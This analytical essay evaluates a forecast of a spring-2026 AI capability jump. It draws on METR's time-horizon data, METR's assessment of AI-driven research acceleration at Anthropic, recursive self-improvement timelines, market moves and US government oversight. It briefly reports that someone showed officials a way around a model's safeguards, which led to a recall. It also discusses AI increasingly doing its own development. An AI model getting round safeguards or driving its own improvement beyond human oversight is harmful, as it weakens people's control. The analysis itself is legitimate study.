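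| Better estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research | Informal staff surveys | One in November, with much of its evidence withheld |
| The price of computing power | Up 30% in four months | Undecided |

The first indicator was the most specific, and it was not met. Its six-hour target was demanding, equal to about seven months of progress or more on METR's trends, so a model could miss it and still be well ahead of those trends.

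The second was weakly positive at first, but the next two big releases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July, were below the trend. If a lasting acceleration had started in spring, they should have continued it.

The best guide to revenue is Anthropic's forecast to investors, which implies at least twelvefold growth in the year or so to the summer of 2026, slightly faster than the tenfold trend. That is far slower than the 81-fold annualised rate that Todd calculated for the first three months of 2026 and doubted could last. Revenue also depends on how many customers a company wins from its rivals, so fast growth at Anthropic does not mean that AI as a whole improved faster.

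The new estimate of research speed came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw much more than outsiders normally do, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The estimate also describes October, so it is a poor guide to what happened in April.

Computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, so the price increase in early 2026 was striking. Byrd's remark on 28 April about a "massive shortage of compute" suggests that demand stayed high, but ordinary growth in the number of customers can cause a shortage even if the models aren't improving any faster.

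Of the five indicators, one failed, two were mildly favourable and two were largely inconclusive. Someone unsure in April whether AI progress was accelerating had no strong reason to be much surer by the end of June.

### Whether capability doubled

The bank's ten-to-two rule predicted a doubling but gave no unit, so the best we can do is try several:

| Measure | Before April | April to June | Improvement |
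|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 12 hours | 16 hours or more | at least 1.3-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 70 minutes | 186 minutes | 2.7-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro problems failed | 42.3% | 19.7% | 2.1-fold |
| Humanity's Last Exam questions missed | 53.6% | 43.2% | 1.2-fold |
| GDPval comparisons lost | 17.0% | 15.1% | 1.1-fold |

For the last three rows, "twice as capable" means half as many failures. By that definition, capability doubled in software engineering but fell far short of doubling in office work and academic knowledge. Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so it can't be used to tell whether capability doubled.

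Users' impressions are also inconclusive. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Opus 4.7, described "a step-change in capability", The Decoder reported. The same company put the improvement in coding efficiency over the previous models at around 50%, which is less than a doubling. It argued, perhaps correctly, that this was enough to turn an assistant into something that could work alone.

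Even a true doubling would not show that progress had sped up. METR's time horizons had been doubling every three to four months since 2024, so on that measure, a spring model twice as capable as the best winter model would have fit the existing trend.

### The verdict

Byrd was right about the date and about his general expectation of much better models. But the note also predicted a "non-linear increase" that would be evident by June, and that forecast was wrong for the frontier as a whole. Progress that quarter was average on the broadest available measure, and three of the five labs contributed nothing to it.

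The bank's best defence is that averages hide important changes. A fund manager who owned software shares in April needed to know that one lab's model could suddenly write working exploits and solve far more programming problems, and a broad index would not have shown this. The forecast deserves partial credit for that reason. Anthropic's gain was probably one to seven months above trend, depending on the measure, with the largest estimates for hacking and for Anthropic's own index. But Byrd had forecast a jump by five companies that had all assembled far more compute, and one company pulling ahead in two skills is a smaller and different event.

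METR could not measure longer tasks, so a very large jump in the 50% horizon could have happened without anyone being able to prove it. The conclusion about long, independent work is therefore less certain than the one about general capability.

### What came after June

Models kept improving quickly. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where a computer can check the answer. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presented METR's results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that judgement lagged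 behind. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

These later gains do not count in Morgan Stanley's favour, because the forecast was about April to June. Without those dates, it would have been only a general prediction that AI would improve. If a success in November counted, so would one the following March, and the forecast could never fail.

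Even a breakthrough in the autumn would be compatible with steady progress. Epoch AI's trend line rises by about six points between early June and late November without any acceleration. A hard problem stays unsolved until a model is good enough to solve it, so gradual improvement can produce a sudden run of solutions.

If METR ran Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its new, longer tasks, the results could show whether there was a jump in capabilities in April that the old tasks were too short to detect.

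## Whether compute was the cause, or AI doing AI research

Morgan Stanley attributed the jump it expected to one cause, a tenfold rise in computing power. The clearest jump of the spring was Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have trained that model with much more compute, found better training methods, used AI to speed up its research, or caught up with OpenAI after a slow period. Several of these are probably true, and their effects are hard to separate because a lab with more chips can also test more ideas.

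The best evidence came in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the company had sped up, and they guessed that AI was by then responsible for most of the speed-up. This counts against the bank's view that compute was the cause, but the evidence applies more to the autumn than to the spring.

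### The compute behind Mythos Preview

There is no reliable public figure for the model's training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that it was about 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, but called this speculation.

Greenblatt's figure would be twice the 5 × 10^26 operations of Grok 4, which xAI had released nine months earlier. At Epoch AI's usual estimate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 in that time, so his figure is on the long-run trend or slightly below it. It would still be a tenfold increase for Anthropic if the company's previous model had used only 10^26. This is possible, but outsiders have no good estimate for that model either.

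There were other signs that Mythos Preview was unusually large. Leaked information described a new tier of models above Opus, and Anthropic charged more for it than for Opus. Size matters because training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model five times as large needs five times the compute to train on the same data, and it also costs about five times as much to run, which is why a high price suggests a large model. But chips were scarce, and Anthropic was selling to a few partners who valued the model highly, so it could have charged more for a model of any size.

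The comparison with Opus 4.7, which stayed close to Anthropic's old trend, is more informative. Anthropic released the two models so close together that it could presumably have used any general improvement in training for both. The obvious difference between them is size. This is the best argument for the bank's explanation, though Opus 4.7 may have been an update of a model Anthropic started before the new methods were ready.

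### Whether five labs reached ten times

There is no public evidence that all five labs trained a spring model on ten times the compute of its predecessor. The size of the improvements suggests that most did not. If compute gets all the credit for recent progress, a tenfold increase adds about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic gained 7.5 points between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which implies

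10^(7.5/20) ≈ 2.4 times the compute.

If compute accounts for only half the gain and better methods for the other half, the estimate is still only about three times. OpenAI's gain of 3.1 points implies even less, about 1.4 times if compute accounts for all of it.

Meta is the exception. Its gain of almost 20 points over a year is about what ten times the compute should produce. But Meta could also adopt methods that its rivals had already developed.

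Anthropic and OpenAI could have used ten times the compute and gained much less from it than usual. In that case the bank was right about the compute but wrong that ten times the compute doubles capability. The two companies could also have used the new chips for something other than the spring models. Either way, the argument that the chip orders would lead to twice the capability by June fails.

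### Better methods, or one lab catching up

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research done without significant help from AI, but did not share the details. In the system card, the technical document it published with the model, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on its progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and that AI helped mostly with engineering and much less with research judgment.

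Outsiders could not check Anthropic's statement. The company had a reason to be cautious about declaring an AI-driven doubling, which its safety policy treats as a warning threshold, but it was also selling AI as a tool for skilled work and so had a reason to boast. Since Anthropic was playing down its own product, the statement is more credible than the usual claims in a launch announcement.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. That growth could explain why the whole industry sped up, but not why Anthropic pulled ahead in April, unless Anthropic expanded or improved this training more than its rivals did.

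Anthropic's curve is steeper partly because the company was catching up. But catching up isn't really a separate cause, because a company catches up by means such as more chips, better researchers or methods that others have shown to work.

### How much AI was helping in the spring

To estimate AI's contribution, researchers try to measure "uplift", the factor by which AI makes a person more productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines the term strictly. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every employee do four hours of work in each hour that passes, at the same quality and without AI. The speed-up has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding.

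Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold in an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. The respondents volunteered and chose from fixed options, and Anthropic warned against relying on quick reactions to such a question.

There are good reasons to distrust self-reports in general. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Survey results also depend on the question. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median answers were that AI had made people three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That month METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

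Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to avoid self-reports by using a figure that Anthropic had published in June. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that research needs equal parts coding and everything else:

research output = (coding)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If coding rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This figure barely changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, a shortage of other work soon holds researchers back, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, and they would spend the hours saved on the other work. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same amount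 of code.

The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as good as the old. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who used AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Nate Rush, a colleague, objected that much of the new code might also have very little value, in which case the real increase could be closer to 2.5-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa allowed for some of this and estimated an uplift of about 2.5.

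Even a correct uplift figure overstates how much faster AI improves, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt suggested the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies this formula with experiment compute held constant. The last column assumes two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. This roughly reproduces Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast.

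| Basis of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written in late 2025 (2.5 times the baseline) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Code written in April to June 2026 (8 times) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, allowing for longer code | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The same, with Rush's objections | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Staff poll, April 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

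The first row matters most for the spring models, because Anthropic must have done much of the research behind Mythos Preview by the end of 2025. On these assumptions, AI was speeding up overall progress by about 20% at that time, which is too little to explain a model several months ahead of the trend. This agrees with Anthropic's account that people made the important advances.

The exponents are guesses, though, and Anthropic's were very different. It estimated in the spring that doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 40, which implies an exponent for labour of only 0.19. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of about 3.5 to double the speed of research alone. Even if we knew exactly how productive each researcher was, this disagreement would leave a wide range for the effect on AI progress.

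### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

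METR also received scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could first use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who saw only the public releases could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's staff did not try these models themselves.

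The comparison is between Anthropic's progress since October 2025 and its progress from March 2024 until then, on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index:

| Analysis | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
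| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be noticeable, so the scores alone are not strong evidence for a doubling. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, and at least one member of its team disagreed with the conclusion.

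More than half of the extra speed disappears when the analysis includes other developers. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the improvement. For Morgan Stanley's forecast, which covered the five largest US labs, 1.4 is the more relevant number.

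All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, whose answers can be checked by a computer or against clear instructions. News summaries tended to omit that limit. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) began by stating that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

### What METR could not publish

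Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Readers would need this material to judge whether better methods or AI assistance was the cause.

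METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed facts that an organisation promoting its host might have left out. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

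Outsiders might still disagree about what the removed evidence shows if they could see it. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. But with access, outsiders could at least look for mistakes, which they currently can't do for the most important parts of the argument.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

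METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR gave no estimate for spring 2026, so its October guess doesn't show what produced Mythos Preview.

The interviews offer some support for both AI and ordinary growth as causes. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

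In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is less absurd than it sounds beside a doubling, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument works backwards from the result:

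1. Progress comes from research and from larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, research has to advance about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (The range allows for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.)
2. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute does not grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
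3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times in all.

The result is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff reported. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because other reasonable assumptions could have given 5 or 20, and nobody has shown that the staff's estimates are accurate. With the exponent Anthropic used in the spring, a twelvefold uplift would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

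Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) questioned the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on its old path. It argued that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula would then attribute 55% of the speed-up in research to labour and 45% to the added compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% lowers AI's share to 44%. Tadepalli also concluded that AI's share falls below half.

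The weakness of this argument is that it infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. One could also say that AI caused the extra spending on experiments and deserves the credit for both. But Tadepalli's distinction matters for judging Morgan Stanley's claim. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute used in experiments may still have helped a great deal. A loose version of the bank's claim, that labs with many more chips would improve faster, may therefore be true. That would not support the ten-to-two rule, which depends on larger training runs.

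The most likely explanation for the spring models is a large new model and human research at a company that had been slightly behind, with some help from AI. Compute probably contributed to Mythos Preview, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause, or that the rest of the industry had the tenfold increase the bank relied on.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further improvement.

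METR read a private version of the report. Brinsa reported that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two", which is a fair criticism because the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than its distance from two.

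METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when its progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

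Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. Whether it has depends partly on how strictly one reads the rule. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI alone has sped it up about 1.7 times, which is less than two.

### Recursive self-improvement by early 2027

Morgan Stanley repeated Jimmy Ba's prediction that loops of recursive self-improvement would probably go live within twelve months, which means by early 2027. Whether it comes true depends heavily on what counts as a loop. Anthropic's models already help to build their successors, and those successors help more. By that loose definition, the prediction came true in 2026, and was arguably already true when Ba made it.

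The stricter definition requires AI to do the work with little human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, described a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and added "We are not there yet". METR similarly concluded that in October AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

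Anthropic's internal tests show that AI is strongest at engineering. The company regularis asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a different skill, and METR's staff found no use for any of the tests of AI that models designed for them in November.

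Professional forecasters of AI progress moved sharply towards Ba's view during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading lab would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier than those in April.

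Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected an AI that could replace a lab's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Even these faster forecasts mostly allow more time than Ba did.

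The November forecasts rely heavily on one assessment whose central evidence is secret, so they add little independent support. If METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, the forecast dates are probably too early. METR's result was surprising even to people who study the question closely. Mowshowitz noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A faster pace is also different from a loop. If AI doubles the speed of progress and the speed then stays there, the trend is steeper but still steady. In a loop, better models raise the speed again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis.

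Much of the evidence will become public only after a delay, because labs use their models internally before they release or describe them. Mid-2027 is therefore a reasonable time to judge a prediction that expires a few months earlier. Four observations would support it:

- An AI system has carried out major parts of designing and training a new model, including the choice of experiments, while people mainly set the goal and approved the spending.
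- The new model is at least as good as one that the lab's researchers would have produced in the same time.
- The pace of progress has risen well above twice the old rate. From October 2026 to June 2027, a steady doubling would produce 16 months' worth of progress at the old rate, and a tripling 24.
- Training runs and compute for experiments have not grown fast enough to explain the rise.

The third may be hard to establish. METR's estimate for a whole year had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so eight more months of scores might not distinguish a steady doubling from a tripling. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If evaluators can again publish only their conclusions, the public will have to trust them on whether a loop has begun.

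## Whether investors, governments and cyber defenders were unprepared

Morgan Stanley told its clients only that the market was unprepared, and later writers added governments and the world. "Unprepared" means something different for investors, governments and cyber defenders. Investors are unprepared if share prices don't yet reflect what is coming. A government is unprepared if it can't judge a dangerous new model, or has no agreed and lawful way to act on its judgment. Cyber defenders are unprepared if attackers can get powerful new hacking tools before defenders have fixed the flaws those tools would exploit.

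By these standards, investors were already frightened of AI when the bank warned them, the US government improvised most of its response, and defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

### Software shares fell early and then recovered

The bank's February figures are good evidence that investors were paying attention. Its strategists estimated that the share of the MSCI Europe index that investors saw as threatened by AI had risen from 4% to 24% in a month. It had been 7% just a week earlier, according to Deep News. Banks made up 14 of the 24 percentage points, and investors worried about them mainly because AI might cause deflation and job losses across the economy. Some investors were therefore already thinking about the broad effects that the March note would describe.

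The estimate is the strategists' judgement of other people's fears, so it is weaker evidence than a price, but prices had moved too. Investors were still debating how exposed some companies were to AI, and shares in those companies went from 24 times annual earnings at the start of 2025 to 16.4 times by mid-February. StockCharts' *The Claude Crash* reports that IGV, a US fund of software shares, had fallen 28% from its September 2025 peak before the March note.

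Mythos Preview added fairly little to that fall. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced the model, IGV dropped 3.9% to its lowest close since November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). That left it down more than 27% for the year, but nearly nine-tenths of that loss had come before 9 April. An index of companies that sell software by subscription lost 9% over the week, which accounts for only about 6 percentage points of its almost 40% decline for the year.

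Investors also sold shares in security companies, even though easier hacking should increase demand for protection. Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne fell between 4.9% and 6.5% on 9 April, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026). Two days earlier, a fund manager told Bloomberg in *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026) that software investors were "selling first and asking questions later". These investors knew about AI but had not worked out how it would affect each company.

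By 3 July, IGV was 35% above its April low, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). If the low was close to the price on 9 April, the fund had recovered nearly all of its loss for the year. During the recovery, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Fable 5. The recovery suggests that investors had overestimated the threat to software companies, or at least came to think so. If they had underestimated it, the new models should have pushed the shares down further.

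The recovery fits Byrd's advice in April to sort the winners from the losers. Shares of Snowflake, which sells data software, rose 36% in late May after it reported strong earnings. A client who followed the April advice would have done better than one who sold software stocks because of the March warning.

### Chip shares doubled and then slumped

The March note advised clients to own AI infrastructure, which looked like excellent advice until late June. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, doubled in the first half of the year (van Doorn, 2026, *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*). It then fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008 (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*).

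| Date in 2026 | Chip index, change since the start of the year |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | more than +60% |
| 22 June (record high) | about +105% |
| 13 July | +83% |
| 31 July | about +58% |

The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026) gives the May figure, and BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026) gives the one for 13 July. The other two are calculated from the size of the falls. Someone who bought in mid-May had made roughly no gain by the end of July, while someone who had held since January was still well up.

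The rise in chip shares is the best market evidence for Morgan Stanley's claim that investors were unprepared, since few people who sold those shares in January can have expected it. But it doesn't show that investors were surprised by what AI models could do. Chipmakers' profits grew because chips were scarce and their prices rose, which can happen without any leap in AI capability. The figures also count from January, so they include gains made before the bank published its forecast in March.

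The slump came just as the forecast window closed. Investors had begun to doubt that the big technology companies would keep spending so much, and worried about open-source models that need less hardware. Falling prices then forced some funds to sell, and even an investor who had expected rapid AI progress evidently lost money. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very fast progress in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", and his fund of the same name had to sell billions of dollars of shares to meet its lenders' demands. It had invested in Sandisk, a memory chip maker whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year and lost almost half their value in July.

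The hyperscalers, which buy most of these chips, had a weaker spring. The largest technology shares lost momentum while chipmakers led the market, according to Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026). In late July, Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory* still described Microsoft and Alphabet as weak. By then the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was 9.5% below its June record, although the broader market was still near its all-time high, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

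On 30 July, in the podcast episode *Blind Spots in the AI Infrastructure Selloff*, Byrd (2026) blamed the slump on profit-taking, crowded positions and forced selling, and said that demand for AI had not weakened. A week earlier, Ariana Salvatore, Morgan Stanley's head of public policy research, had said on the same podcast that the bank's US equity strategists preferred hyperscalers to chipmakers for the next several months. The two views are compatible because Byrd was talking about the longer term, but clients who owned chip shares in July might have been unsure which to act on.

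Byrd mainly argued that companies had barely started paying for AI. The median employee at a large company generated less than $11 a month in usage fees, he said, while a task that cost $2 to $5 to run could save the employer $55. If those estimates are right, spending could grow a lot. Low spending could also mean that most companies have found few tasks worth automating.

He was at least partly right about forced selling, since Vlastelica reported a large example of it. But if the bank treats a rise in chip shares as proof that the market was unprepared, and dismisses a fall as technical, no price movement can be evidence against its forecast.

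### What a share price can show

A share price changes when investors learn something they did not expect, so a sharp move is evidence of surprise. But the size of the move depends on both how surprised they were and how much the news matters.

Suppose a software company would be worth 100 without an AI leap and 100 − d after one, and investors think the leap has a probability p. Beforehand, the shares should trade at 100 − p × d. When the leap comes, the price falls by the fraction

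(1 − p) × d / (100 − p × d)

The size of a price fall alone doesn't show how well investors had prepared. If the leap would destroy 30% of a company's value and investors were already 90% sure of it, the share price falls by about 4% when it arrives. The price also falls by about 4% if the leap would destroy only 4.5% of the value and investors gave it a 10% chance. Investors were well prepared for a large loss in the first case and poorly prepared for a small one in the second. IGV's 3.9% drop on 9 April is compatible with either.

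A price also cannot show which news moved it. Reuters linked the fall on 9 April to Mythos Preview, but also mentioned a fragile ceasefire between the US and Iran and worries about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Zscaler's shares fell 8.8%, the most of the security companies Reuters listed, but a broker downgraded them the same day. *Software stocks selloff* (2026), on the financial site Investing.com, also cited a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and critical comments by the investor Michael Burry.

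Economists can remove some of this noise by subtracting the amount a share would normally move with the whole market. This roughly corrects for the ceasefire, but it can't separate the effects of two AI announcements in the same week.

If investors sold chip shares in the July slump because open-source models had become good and cheap, then better AI had lowered the price of what the bank recommended. Byrd replied that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the Jevons paradox. That often happens, but it isn't guaranteed, and it can take longer than an investor is willing to wait.

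Investors underestimated how much chipmakers would earn in the first half of 2026, but there is little evidence for Morgan Stanley's claim that they were unprepared for better models.

### What the US government had ready

The US government already had some preparations in place in April. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

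The government had no settled rule for what to do if a test went badly. On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump had rescinded President Biden's order asking developers to evaluate their models' safety and report on models with possible military uses. The Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" early in 2026. When the company then produced the model that most worried officials, the White House had to look for ways around its own blacklist, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

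| Step in 2026 | What existed before April | What officials improvised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: meeting with bank chiefs | Bank supervision, and capital rules covering cyberattacks | A meeting at short notice about one AI model |
| 5 May: testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Little; three more companies joined |
| 2 June: executive order | CAISI's testing | Early access, a danger threshold and a clearinghouse for software flaws |
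| 12 June: export order to Anthropic | A 2018 export law | Its use against an AI model that people reach over the internet |
| 26 June: access for trusted partners | Nothing | Exemptions for chosen organisations |

The meeting with the banks took place on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest US banks to make sure they knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). One of them was Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick. The bank's analysts had warned clients about AI four weeks earlier.

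Officials could hardly have met the banks on the day of the model's release without advance notice, and Anthropic says it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with them beforehand. Although news reports called the meeting urgent, many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Warning the most exposed companies within hours is roughly what a prepared government would do. Canada's central bank met its own lenders three days later.

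The executive order took another eight weeks. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed a ceremony because he feared a similar policy could cost America its technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence.

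### The order of 12 June

Ten days later, with seven weeks left to set the threshold, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had been public for three days. The department's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the US, could use either model in any country. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

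According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials had examined the model beforehand and still had no agreed standard for deciding whether another weakness justified a recall.

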